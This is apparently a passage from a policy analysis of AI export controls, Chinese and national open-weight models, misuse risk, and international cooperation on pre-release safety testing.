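Matching restraint would also hurt defenders, who sometimes rely on Chinese open models, as Hugging Face did. If Beijing stopped new releases, a foreign hospital or bank that Washington had excluded could use only older models. The two governments could reduce this harm by giving vetted defenders in other countries access to their hosted models, but neither has an obvious reason to help its rival's defenders.

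### National and regional models

Critics of the June 2026 directive predicted that excluded countries would turn to Chinese models or build their own. The shift to Chinese models had already begun. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Singapore's national AI programme was reported in January 2026 to have built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. The directive may have given governments another reason to continue the shift.

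These models also add little to the risk of misuse unless their makers add dangerous skills or remove the remaining refusals. Attackers already have Qwen itself, and developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of it on Hugging Face.

A new national model would increase misuse risk if it was better at hacking or biology than the open models available at its release and attackers could get it. Europe's sovereignty package and Britain's planned national model are so far only funding or plans, so they don't meet either condition. If either leads to a strong hosted model with good monitoring, excluded users could use that instead of downloading an unmonitored model, which would be safer. The risk would come from publishing a strong model's weights. A government can become independent of foreign providers by keeping the weights on its own computers, without publishing them.

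China is offering other countries access as a form of aid. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. The Commerce Ministry says the new export controls don't target any country, but it also promises the organization's members easier exports for joint projects. China's system may therefore favour a group of countries, as the AI Diffusion rule did. This would mainly affect technology that companies transfer privately, because anyone can download the open models.

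### Cooperation across the divide

The two blocs still share an interest in keeping criminals and terrorists from using either side's models. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said China wants talks with other countries "on the basis of mutual respect" about the spread of AI technology and losing control of it. The unofficial dialogue Brookings described has so far only explored such cooperation.

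Safety work in China varies a lot between organisations. Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework analyses threats in ways Western researchers would recognise, but DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models far more people use, have published little about the attackers they worry about. Foreign governments can therefore discuss threats more easily with Chinese researchers than with some of the companies that decide which models to release.

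Yuyuan Tantian argues that open weights let many more institutes and governments look for dangers in a leading model, because testing one takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it. That is true, and the British and American tests of Kimi and GLM are good examples. But testers who find a danger in published weights can only warn people about it.

International agreements have so far brought together countries that already have close ties. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. China's absence matters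 most when attackers who lose access to restricted models switch to others, because Chinese developers make the strongest models those attackers can download.

A narrower arrangement could do more to make open releases safer, without either government lifting its export controls. Chinese developers would give foreign institutes access to each model on the day it launched as a hosted service, and would delay publishing the weights if the test results were alarming. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the weights, but the British results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came more than a month after them, when attackers already had the model. Moonshot published each model's weights about 12 days after its hosted launch, and the two institutes needed only a week for their first report on Kimi K3.
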